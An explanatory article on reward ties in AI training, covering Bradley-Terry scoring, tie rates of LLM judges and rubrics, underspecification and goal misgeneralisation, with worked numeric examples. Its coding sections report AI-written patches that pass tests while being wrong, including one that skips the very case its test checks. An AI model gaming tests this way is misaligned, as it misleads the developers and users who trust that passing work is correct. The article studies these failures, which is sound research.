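# Reward ties and near-ties as a cause of divergent behaviour outside training

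## What is a reward tie, and how can it cause trouble later?

A reward tie occurs when two different actions receive the same, or nearly the same, score during an AI system's training. Training uses these scores to make high-scoring actions more likely and low-scoring actions less likely, so when two actions score equally, something other than the score determines which one the trained system takes. Usually the choice does not matter. But the two actions may differ in a way the score does not measure, and the difference may appear only in situations that were not part of training.

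In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, and the score is called the reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step the thermostat measures the temperature, switches the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The rule that determines the switch position from the temperature is called the policy. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, and training searches for a policy with a high expected return. Policies can tie even in this simple example. One that holds the room at 68.5°F and one that holds it at 71.5°F both receive a reward of 1 at every step, although the warmer room costs more to heat in winter.

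For a language model, the prompt corresponds to the temperature, a complete response is one action, and the model is the policy. The reward can come from an automatic check, such as running a program against tests. Where no such check exists, developers train a second model, the reward model, to score responses.

The situations a system encounters after training rarely match those in training exactly. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift and call the new situations out-of-distribution.

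### How comparisons become scores

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a person or another AI model marks the better one. The usual way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, and the margin is the difference r(A) − r(B). A margin of 0 means a 50% chance that a judge prefers A, a margin of 1 about 73%, and a margin of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(margin), where each margin is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's.

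Reward ties hold only between responses to the same prompt, because the reward model's fit depends only on the differences between those responses' scores. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that one can add any constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt, and a different constant for each prompt, without changing the fit. Two responses to different prompts are therefore not tied just because both score 2.

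The original model also doesn't allow ties, so one response must win and the other must lose. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) traces the extensions that allow a third outcome. Rao and Kupper's 1967 extension adds a threshold that a difference must exceed before it counts as a win. Davidson's, from 1970, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two items' strengths. Lambert's standard recipe for reward models uses the two-outcome version.

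### Exact ties, near-ties, true ties and false ties

Two actions are exactly tied when they receive the same score. Pass/fail rewards often produce exact ties, because every response that passes gets a 1. A reward model outputs real numbers and rarely gives two responses the same score, so near-ties are more common, where the gap is smaller than the error or noise in the scoring. Suppose retraining a reward model from a different random starting point typically changes the margin between two responses' scores by 0.3. A margin of 0.1, which corresponds to a 52.5% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, is then very weak evidence about which response is better.

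A tie can be true or false, however close the scores are. In a true tie, the two actions are equally good for the purpose at hand. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses pairs of equally useful responses that differ only in spurious features, which are properties such as length that correlate with quality in the training data but do not make a response better. In a false tie, one action is better than the other, but the reward omits the difference. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) writes the true reward as R_true = R_train + R_missing. In that notation, two actions form a false tie when they have equal R_train but unequal R_missing.

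Tests of computer code regularly produce false ties because passing every available test is necessary for a program to be correct but not sufficient, as *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains. A failed test is good evidence of a fault, but a program can pass every test and still have faults the tests don't cover, in which case it gets the same score as a correct program.

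A reward model can also give different scores to equally good outputs. According to *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for generated video, the standard Bradley-Terry model often gives sizeable margins to pairs that people call tied. This is probably because training only on wins and losses does nothing to keep the margins of tied pairs near zero. Searching a reward model's scores for small margins will therefore miss some true ties.

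### Two patches that pass the same tests

A coding model that has to repair a bug might write either of two patches. Both pass all 20 tests, so each earns a reward of 1. One patch works on every input, while the other handles only the kinds of input that the tests contain. If 40% of the inputs that the software receives after training are of other kinds, the first patch is right every time and the second is right 60% of the time.

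Let p be the probability that the policy writes the narrow patch. The policy's average training reward is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1, whatever p is. Its accuracy on later inputs is 1 − 0.4p.

| How often the policy writes the narrow patch | Average training reward | Right on later inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 100% |
| Half the time | 1 | 80% |
| Always | 1 | 60% |

All three rows earn the same training reward. A developer who watches the reward would see no difference between a training run that ends at p = 0.1 and one that ends at p = 0.9, but the first would later be right 96% of the time and the second 64%.

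*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a real pair much like this one. In SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, creating a point with the real coordinates 1 and 2 crashed under a certain setting, with an error about imaginary coordinates. The developers corrected the faulty check for imaginary numbers, while an AI tool's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was active. Both patches pass the tests, but with the AI tool's patch, the library accepts points with imaginary coordinates under that setting.

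A tie differs from a reward that ranks the worse action higher. Suppose one of the 20 tests is badly written and fails the general patch, which then earns 0 while the narrow patch earns 1. The average training reward becomes p, the probability of writing the narrow patch. Training then tends to raise p until the policy always writes the narrow patch and is right 60% of the time, so longer training makes the policy worse. In a tie, the reward doesn't favour either patch, and p may end up anywhere, including at 0, where the policy always writes the general patch.

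A narrow patch, which passes the tests but is wrong, ties with the general patch and beats every patch that fails. If a policy has so far produced only failing patches and narrow ones, training pushes it towards the narrow ones. This is why *The Verification Horizon* (2026), an analysis of rewards for coding agents, can describe false positives (wrong solutions that pass) as reinforcing incorrect behaviour. For the narrow patch to rank above the general one, there must be false negatives (correct solutions that fail).

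### Actions, reward models and policies

The patches are tied actions under one reward. Reward models can also tie, by fitting the same comparisons equally well, and so can policies, by earning the same return in training. Writers sometimes conflate these three kinds of tie, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

Tied actions often produce tied policies. In the patch example, every value of p gives a different policy with the same return. But actions that earn the same immediate reward may not produce tied policies if they affect later rewards differently. If the thermostat's room is at 71.5 degrees, both switch positions earn the reward of 1 for that step, but leaving the heater on takes the room past 72 and loses the next step's reward. In tasks with many steps, actions should therefore be compared by their immediate reward plus the expected reward from then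 on.

Two policies can also earn the same total reward even when no actions are tied. For example, two coding models may each solve 90 of 100 tasks but fail on different sets of ten. On each task where their results differ, one response scores 1 and the other scores 0.

The best-known example of tied policies comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained an agent in CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the far right in the training levels, so "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same return. When the researchers placed coins at random after training, the agent generally ignored them and ran competently to the end of the level. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made the two policies' returns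 differ and greatly reduced the failure.

Two reward models can be tied with each other even if neither has a tie of its own. They can agree on every comparison in the data and still rank a new pair of responses in opposite orders, each by a large margin. Eisenstein and colleagues observed such disagreement among reward models of similar accuracy, a case of what is known in machine learning as underspecification. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that several reward functions can remain compatible with the data even when the data are infinite. They also give an exact test of whether this ambiguity matters. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would generate, and g(R) what one wants to compute from R, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies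 g(R₁) = g(R₂). The constants in the Bradley-Terry model pass this test when the aim is to choose the best response to each prompt, because adding the same number to every response's score doesn't change their order.

Ambiguity in a learned reward that is harmless in training can become harmful when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of complete runs do not constrain the reward for events that cannot happen in the training environment, so a learned reward may assign them any value. Demonstrations by an expert leave even more undetermined. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal odds, and the true reward is 1 for each. A learned reward of 2 for X and 0 for Y has the same average, so the expert's behaviour cannot distinguish the two rewards. In a new environment where X occurs nine times in ten, the true average is still 1, but the learned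 average is 1.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that shifting reward between outcomes in this way can give the learned reward any average value for every action whose odds have changed.

### When a tie does harm

Most ties are harmless. Two proofs can be equally sound, and two functions can differ only in their variable names. A reward that scored every such pair differently would have to rely on arbitrary distinctions. A tie causes harm only when the tied actions differ in something that matters and later conditions expose the difference. In the patch example, the expected loss is the probability of the narrow patch times the share of inputs on which it fails, or 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 percentage points. If that share were 1%, the same policy would lose half a percentage point, and few users would notice.

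Whether a difference matters depends on what the designers wanted, which the reward may not reflect. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is an error only if the designers cared about lines rather than yellow things.

Xu proves a related result for the case where the missing part of the reward counts from the start. A policy that is optimal for the training reward is suboptimal under the true reward if, in some situation it reaches, an equally rewarded action does better on the missing part than the policy does on average. In the patch example, the missing part lowers the reward by 0.4 for the narrow patch and by 0.2 on average for an evenly split policy, so the general patch has an advantage of 0.2 over that policy's average.

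*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often both conditions hold for real code, using 873 patches from the data behind an open coding agent. Every patch had passed its task's tests, as had the reference fix, so these are directly measured ties. Of the 873 patches, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference on at least one input, but only 169 (19.4%) did so on an input that the bug report describes. An AI reviewer judged 91 of those 169 harmless, 60 wrong and 18 unclear. The harmless differences were mostly in ordering, formatting or random draws. The 60 wrong patches make up 6.9% of the total, and one of them passes by skipping the exact case that its test checks. These labels are less certain than the execution results, since no person reviewed them and a second AI reviewer found more wrong fixes. The 361 patches that differ only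 on inputs outside the bug report were not judged. Wang and colleagues used human judgement on patches from three other tools. They found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the developers' fix, and that 28.6% of the divergent patches they inspected were certainly incorrect.

Neither study trained a model on the ties it found. Zhang (2026) did so in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* and found little damage. Zhang trained a small model twice on the same 250 Python tasks, once with the original tests, about three per task, and once with a separate set of roughly a hundred per task. About half of the programs that the weak tests rewarded but the larger set rejects were actually wrong. After 400 training steps, the two versions differed by 0.20 percentage points on held-out tasks, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points. The share of wrongly rewarded programs settled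 within the first few steps and did not grow after that, which is consistent with a reward that does not favour one tied program over another. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

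## How often do rewards tie, and where do the ties come from?

How often rewards tie depends heavily on how developers compute them. In measurements from 2025 and 2026, some reward models that output decimals gave exact ties on about 1% of response pairs or less, while some language models that rate responses in whole numbers gave them on more than two thirds.

The tie rate here is the share of pairs of responses to the same prompt that receive the same score. Counting distinct scores instead gives a very different number. If a judge scores 100 responses to one prompt and spreads the scores evenly over ten values, 90 of the scores repeat a value, but only 9% of the possible pairs tie. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) tests a model judge on tables transcribed by AI systems, and replaces a count based on distinct scores with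 a rate over pairs. Excluding pairs of identical transcriptions, the judge tied 49.1% of pairs on one dataset and 37.5% on another. Many of these ties were false, since the judge tied 42.2% and 23.6% of the pairs whose measured similarity to the correct table differed by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Pass-or-fail rewards

A reward with only two values has to produce many ties. If each response to a prompt passes independently with probability p, two responses tie with probability p² + (1 − p)². This probability is lowest at p = 0.5, where it is 50%, and reaches 82% at p = 0.9. Two failures also tie, so a program that fails one test out of 20 can earn the same 0 as a program that doesn't run.

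Ties can also cover a whole group of responses. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train language models, samples several responses to a prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If all the rewards are the same, they all equal the average, so they don't favour any response. With a pass rate of 90%, all the responses in a group of eight get the same reward 43% of the time.

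In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) measured how often responses tie on individual pass-or-fail criteria for medical, scientific and general prompts. Depending on the dataset and the model, all responses in a group received the same verdict on 52.3% to 80.5% of criteria.

### Whole-number ratings

For tasks without an automatic check, developers often ask a language model to rate each response on a scale such as 1 to 10. In *IdeaReward*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 21 such judges and reward models on research proposals. They counted an exact tie when two proposals had the same raw score, and a near-tie when the scores differed by less than 0.1 after normalisation within each task. Judges that had to answer in whole numbers often gave exact ties on more than 40 to 60% of pairs. The team's own reward models, which output decimals, gave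 exact ties on 0 to 1.14% of pairs and near-ties on less than 8%.

The benchmark's labels mark one proposal in every pair as better, so by those labels all these ties were false. The labels came from conference decisions, citation counts and expert choices, and they are imperfect. In a check of 200 items, human judgements of the proposals agreed with the labels from decisions and citations 84.5% of the time.

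A finer scale doesn't reduce ties much if the judge uses only a few of its values. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 rated four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 values and tied 66.5% of pairs, while the reference labels tied 16.1%. On a subset of the prompts, rounding the ratings to 20 levels barely changed the tie rate, from 65.1% to 65.2%.

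Landesberg then showed the same judge two responses side by side and asked which was better. On 7,000 pairs, the tie rate fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. In about 87% of the pairs that the separate ratings had tied (3,662 pairs), the reference labels differed. On these, the direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time, ranging from 66.3% where the labels differed slightly to 94.1% where they differed a lot. The judge could therefore detect many differences that its separate ratings had missed. After accounting for token use, however, Landesberg found that comparing every pair among four responses did worse than rating each one separately.

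*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) found a similar loss in a simulated landing task, where judges read descriptions of a spacecraft's state. The stronger of two judges gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half of the pairs tied. When it ranked the descriptions instead, 2.7% of pairs tied. This judge was more accurate than the weaker one at ranking but less accurate at scoring, because its scores clustered at the two extremes.

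### Checklists added into one score

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a response, and the usual reward is the share of the available points that the response earns:

reward = (points for the criteria it meets) / (all available points).

Responses that meet different criteria can earn the same total. Suppose a medical rubric gives one point each for naming the likely condition, advising urgent care, asking about medication and using plain language. A response that meets the first two criteria and a response that meets the last two both score two out of four, although only one tells the patient to seek urgent care. If each of the four criteria has an independent 50% chance of being met, 27% of response pairs tie. With ten such criteria, 18% tie. Adding separate objectives into one reward can produce ties in the same way.

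Yazdani and colleagues measured the share of tied pairs within groups of responses. In groups of eight scored by rubric points, 5.8% of pairs tied on medical prompts and 20.6% on science prompts. A group of eight contains 28 pairs, so almost six pairs per group tied on science prompts, on average. The rates hardly changed for groups of 2 to 32, as one would expect, since they are shares of pairs rather than counts.

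The alternative reward is based on item response theory, a method for analysing exams. It gives each criterion a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply the criterion separates good responses from poor ones. The reward is the quality level that best explains a response's pattern of passes and failures across the criteria. This lowered the tie rates to 3.6% on medical prompts and 19.1% on science prompts.

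Part of this reduction depends on which curve the method uses to relate a response's quality to its chance of meeting a criterion. In a version that treats all criteria as equally discriminating, a Gaussian curve separated 83.3% of the medical pairs and 39.3% of the science pairs in which both responses met the same number of criteria. A logistic curve separated none of them, given the same verdicts and criterion difficulties.

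### Why a decimal score may contain no more information

The last few decimals of a score may be noise. Adding a random number between 0 and 0.001 to every rating would remove nearly all exact ties without adding any information about the responses. In Xin and colleagues' benchmark, for example, Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose reward model with decimal scores, chose the better proposal in 50.4% of the pairs based on conference reviews, no better than guessing. Qwen3.8-27B, a language model used as a judge, reached 62.8%, with each tie counted as half right.

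Moving to a finer scale can have the same problem. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges rate pairs of responses on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10, then compared the ratings with GPT-4's preferences. Subtracting their strict agreement rate, which counts ties as wrong, from their lenient rate, which counts ties as right, gives the tie rate. It was 42.5% to 69.0% on the five-point scale and 22.9% to 47.7% on the ten-point scale. Three of the judges show what happened to the ties:

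| Judge and scale | Agrees with GPT-4 | Tie | Disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, 1 to 5 | 32.5% | 42.8% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, 1 to 10 | 42.6% | 22.9% | 34.5% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

InternLM2.5's ties fell by half, but its correct choices rose by 17.4 percentage points and its wrong ones by 17.8, so random guessing would have done as well on those pairs. The smaller Llama model shows the same pattern. The larger one's correct choices rose by 11.1 points and its wrong ones by 4.3, so the finer scale did reveal some real differences.

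Decimals can add information if they preserve something that rounding would discard. A language model assigns a probability to each possible rating. Suppose 7 is the most likely rating for two responses, but the model gives 8 a 30% chance for the first and a 10% chance for the second, with the rest on 7. The probability-weighted averages are 7.3 and 7.1. Girrbach and colleagues found that such averages matched or beat ten-point ratings for most judges, with gains of up to 5 percentage points in average accuracy.

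Other ways of breaking ties can make the ranking worse. When Landesberg adjusted ratings for response length, which separated many tied pairs, the selected responses improved slightly, but agreement with the reference labels on which of two responses was better fell by 3.7 points.

### Telling a small real gap from noise

One way to check a small gap is to score the responses again. Girrbach and colleagues sampled ten ratings of each response. For the most consistent judges, 70 to 80% of the ratings matched the most common one, but for some judges 40 to 50% did. Averaging reduces this variation. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) averages whole-number ratings from 1 to 10 over several independent calls and records their standard deviation for each response.

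Suppose the standard deviation is 0.8 and each response gets k ratings. The gap between the two averages then has a standard error of 0.8 × √(2/k). If the errors are roughly normal, the chance that the better response comes out ahead is as follows:

| Ratings per response | Standard error of the gap | Real gap of 0.3 | Real gap of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.57 | 70% | 50.1% |
| 16 | 0.28 | 86% | 50.1% |
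| 100 | 0.11 | 99.6% | 50.4% |

A hundred ratings are enough to establish a gap of 0.3, but they can't reliably show which response is better when the gap is 0.001. Reducing the standard error to half of that smaller gap would take about five million ratings per response.

Averaging repeated ratings removes only the errors that vary from one call to the next. If a judge always adds half a point for a longer answer, the average of 100 ratings still includes that half point. A trained reward model normally returns the same score for the same answer every time, so developers have to train several models to see how much a margin varies.

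*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives examples of response pairs scored by ten reward models that other researchers had trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of human preferences. In one example, a user wants help with a running routine, and one response asks what kind of running the user is interested in while the other asks what kind of program the user wants. The average margin was 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across the models. The standard error is about 0.07, so there is no reason to prefer either response based on these scores. Another pair, with an average margin of 0.0 and a standard deviation of 0.36, may well be a false tie because its responses were much less alike. The user asked about the themes of *Oliver Twist*, and one response listed several while the other drifted into the difficulty of providing for children.

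Yazdani and colleagues had a judge repeat its rubric verdicts three times. Any two verdicts on the same criterion agreed about 95% of the time, but the order of the responses was less stable. On a second set of science questions, RaR Science, rubric points tied 60.2% of pairs, and only 63.8% of the remaining pairs kept their order when judged again, so only 25.4% of all pairs had a stable winner. With the item response reward, fitted separately to each rubric, ties fell to 46.8% and stable winners rose to 34.7%. Most of the reduction in ties therefore became stable orderings, although a stable ordering can still be wrong.

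### Annotators who have to choose

Some ties never appear in the training data because most preference datasets require annotators to pick a winner, even when they see no difference between the responses. The Bradley-Terry model then treats these forced choices like any other preference.

Rao and Kupper's extension adds a threshold, α, for the smallest difference that a judge can notice. If d is the margin of response A over response B, then

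P(A wins) = σ(d − α), P(B wins) = σ(−d − α),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set α to ln 3, or about 1.10, so that equally good responses tie half the time. The table uses this value. Its last two columns show the margin that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model would learn from unlimited data, first if annotators choose at random whenever they see a tie, and then if developers discard the ties.

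| True margin | A wins | Tie | B wins | Learned from forced choices | Learned after discarding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% | 0.77 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 87.0% | 11.4% | 1.6% | 2.54 | 3.98 |

In the second row, A wins 47.5% of the time outright and gets half of the 41.5% that are ties, for a total of 68.3%. A Bradley-Terry model needs a margin of 0.77 to produce that percentage, so it understates the true margin of 1. Liu and colleagues derived the general formula in 2024. With θ = e^α,

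learned margin = d + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−d))].

The added term always moves the margin towards zero, by at most log[(1 + θ²)/(2θ)], which is 0.51 in this example. It never reverses the order of two responses. Forced choices therefore make real differences look smaller, and may make some of those differences look like near-ties.

This result assumes that annotators choose at random when they see no difference. If they instead pick the longer response in 60% of ties, then with the same α, the longer of two equally good responses wins 25% + 0.6 × 50% = 55% of the time. The model then learns a margin of ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 in favour of length, a spurious feature.

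Davidson's extension divides the probabilities differently:

P(A wins) = e^d / (1 + e^d + 2νe^(d/2)), P(tie) = 2νe^(d/2) / (1 + e^d + 2νe^(d/2)).

With ν = 1, equally good responses again tie half the time. At a margin of 1, A wins 38.7% of the time, B wins 14.3%, and 47.0% are ties. The ratio of A's wins to B's is exactly e^d, as in the original Bradley-Terry model, so discarding ties leaves the learned margin at 1. Whether discarding ties distorts a reward model therefore depends on which extension describes the annotators better, and we can't tell which does from a dataset without tie labels.

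Liu and colleagues tested a correction for the shrinkage using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With a 160-million-parameter model, the correction raised accuracy on held-out preferences from 53.3% to 60.4% at the best setting of θ. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, one AI judge preferred the corrected version in 55.8% of the comparisons that had a winner, and another preferred it in 53.7%. The gains were modest, and Liu and colleagues had no human labels for ties.

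In the same year, Chen and colleagues studied the practice of discarding ties, as the developers of Llama 3 did when they dropped pairs of similar responses. Adding near-tied pairs to ordinary DPO worsened results in translation and summarisation, but versions of DPO built on the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models could include the pairs without that loss. The researchers identified ties by small gaps in automatic scores, so this experiment didn't use human tie labels either. More recent work includes ties marked by people, such as those in the video comparisons behind *Reward Lightning*. The RewardBench 2 benchmark has a separate subset for ties.

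Asking directly whether two responses are equally good can give a much lower tie rate than comparing their ratings. Liu and colleagues asked two language models this question about the HH-RLHF dataset, which has more than 160,000 pairs. Llama 3 70B labelled 847 pairs as tied (about 0.5%), and Qwen2 72B labelled 3,553 (about 2%), roughly four times as many. Both rates are far below those found on other datasets with judges that give whole-number ratings.

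## Do models that score equally in training behave alike elsewhere?

Models that score equally in training often do about equally well elsewhere, but sometimes they differ widely, and the training score doesn't show which will happen. Much of the evidence comes from models that label images or text, which researchers compare by accuracy on held-out data (unseen examples from the same source as the training data). These studies measure ties in accuracy between whole models, not ties in reward between actions.

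### What underspecification means

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out performance. Which of these models it returns depends on incidental choices, such as the random starting values of a network's weights. The models may rely on different features of the input, and this can go unnoticed until they are given inputs where features that occurred together in training no longer do.

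Underspecification differs from overfitting in that underspecified models all pass the held-out test. An overfitted model has learned accidents of its training examples, so developers can see it do worse on held-out examples.

D'Amour and colleagues also separate underspecification from cases where a misleading feature improves held-out accuracy. Their example is a skin cancer classifier trained on photographs in which doctors had drawn ink around suspicious lesions. The ink reflects the doctors' judgement, so a classifier that uses it will score higher than one that doesn't. Retrained copies should then all use the ink and fail in the same way when it is absent. If the training procedure is underspecified, a model without the fault could have scored just as well, and retrained copies may fail in different ways.

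A standard model of epidemics gives a simple mathematical example. Let β be the rate at which infected people transmit a disease, D the average number of days they remain infectious, and I the number currently infected. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, so

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) × I.

Early case counts therefore determine the growth rate β − 1/D but not β or D separately. The table gives three pairs of β and D with the same growth rate. Its last column shows the largest share of the population infected at one time, calculated from the model's formula 1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / (βD).

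| Days infectious (D) | Transmission rate (β) | Early growth per day | Peak share infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 6% |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 30% |

All three pairs fit the early data almost equally well, yet the highest peak is about 70 times the lowest. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model, the forecast depended on the search's starting value of D. A separate measurement, such as how long patients carry the virus, would show which pair is right.

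### Retraining with a different random seed

Unlike in the epidemic example, nobody can write down all the tied solutions of a large neural network, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled them. They trained the same model several times, changing only a small detail, usually the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made in training. After confirming that the copies had nearly the same held-out score, they ran stress tests, which check a specific requirement under altered conditions or on particular groups of examples. They then asked whether the copies' results on these tests differed by more than sampling noise and whether the held-out score predicted the differences. This method finds only solutions that ordinary training reaches, so it can understate how much the training data leave undetermined.

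The researchers trained 50 copies of the image-recognition network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and made 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, from one pretrained model. The BiT copies differed in the seed and starting weights used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pretrained model to a task. The stress tests used distorted ImageNet photographs and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

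| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. They stayed close together on images with altered brightness and on ObjectNet, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the kind of change. Copies of the larger network varied less on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast. Held-out accuracy was a poor predictor of which copies would handle the distortions best.

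Models with similar accuracy can also give different answers. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on about 25% of ordinary images from the categories ObjectNet covers. They disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet's own images, even though their accuracies on ObjectNet were almost identical.

The medical results are similar but less certain. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on photographs from a type of camera not used in training. Performance varied more across copies on the new camera than on the ordinary test set, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. Two copies had similar calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy) on the familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. Ten copies of a skin condition classifier also varied more within some skin types than overall. Sampling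 noise could easily explain the variation for one of these types but was a less likely explanation for another (p = 0.03), and the researchers call the result exploratory.

The researchers also pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times, giving 100 models per task. On one task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, held-out accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. The stress test used sentences in which the grammar settles the answer but a model might instead guess from gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between the models' gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, about as wide a range as earlier researchers had found across different types of system (0.31 to 0.55). On a second task, rating how similar two sentences are, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

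Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained version tended to resemble one another, so some of the differences between models existed before fine-tuning. Reward models also usually start from pretrained language models, and seeds affect them too.

### Training models to differ

Retraining with new seeds can miss models that score equally well but that ordinary training never reaches. To look for such models directly, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, trained several models at once on the same labels and added a penalty when two models responded to the same small changes in the input. If g₁ and g₂ are the directions of change to which two models are most sensitive at a given example, the penalty is cos²(g₁, g₂). It is 0 when the directions are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. A second penalty kept the models from relying on changes that don't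 occur in natural images, such as a flip in one isolated pixel.

Their clearest test used collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four pictures indicated the correct label, so a model could succeed by using any one of them. Each of four test sets randomised three of the pictures, so that only one still indicated the label.

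| Informative picture | Ordinary training | Best of eight models trained to differ | Trained on the test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| House number | 50% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Clothing | about 50% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Vehicle | 50% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

With two possible labels, guessing would score 50%. Models trained the ordinary way used only the digit, while the models trained to differ used all four pictures. The results in the third column include a further round of fine-tuning. They also depend on picking the best model for each test, which requires labelled examples from the new conditions.

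The researchers also trained models to spot tumours in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images whose test images come from hospitals that were not in the training data. Ordinary training reached 68.4% accuracy on the test hospitals, and the best of 12 models trained to differ reached 81.6%. Accuracy on the training hospitals didn't identify the best model, and the models that did best on one set of new hospitals were typically not the best on another. A small labelled sample did help to identify it, since in a few repeated runs, accuracy on 1% of the test images (fewer than 1,000) correlated almost perfectly with accuracy on the rest.

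If several such models fit the training data equally well, the data do not determine a single solution. Teney and colleagues suggest using the number of models as an indicator of how underspecified a task is, but they leave a thorough check to future work. The number is harder to interpret because it depends on what counts as a meaningful difference between models. Without the second penalty, the researchers could train dozens of models that each relied on one or a few pixels, but that number is little guide to how the models would handle real images.

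The number of solutions also doesn't show how likely ordinary training is to produce each one. The collage task has at least four solutions, but the standard method found only the one that uses the digit. A developer who retrained the model with new seeds might see almost no variation and wrongly conclude that the task had only one solution.

### From labels to goals

When a model acts over many steps, a hidden difference can affect its whole course of action. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation when the model stays competent in a new situation but its behaviour there fits a different goal from the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the model must be capable of the intended task in the new situation, which excludes failures of capability such as a robot falling over. "Goal" here describes behaviour, and the definition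 doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

Shah and colleagues illustrate the problem with a flight-booking assistant that learns from a user's past choices. It scores each flight by weighting its price, number of stops and whether it flies at night. The user's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. In the training examples she always picks a non-stop flight over flights with a stop, and weights of 1, −5 and 2 fit those choices just as well. Suppose she can then choose between a non-stop daytime flight at a price of 3 and a non-stop night flight at a price of 8. Under her true weights, the flights score −3 and −11. An assistant that has learned the other weights scores them 3 and 10, so it books the expensive night flight.

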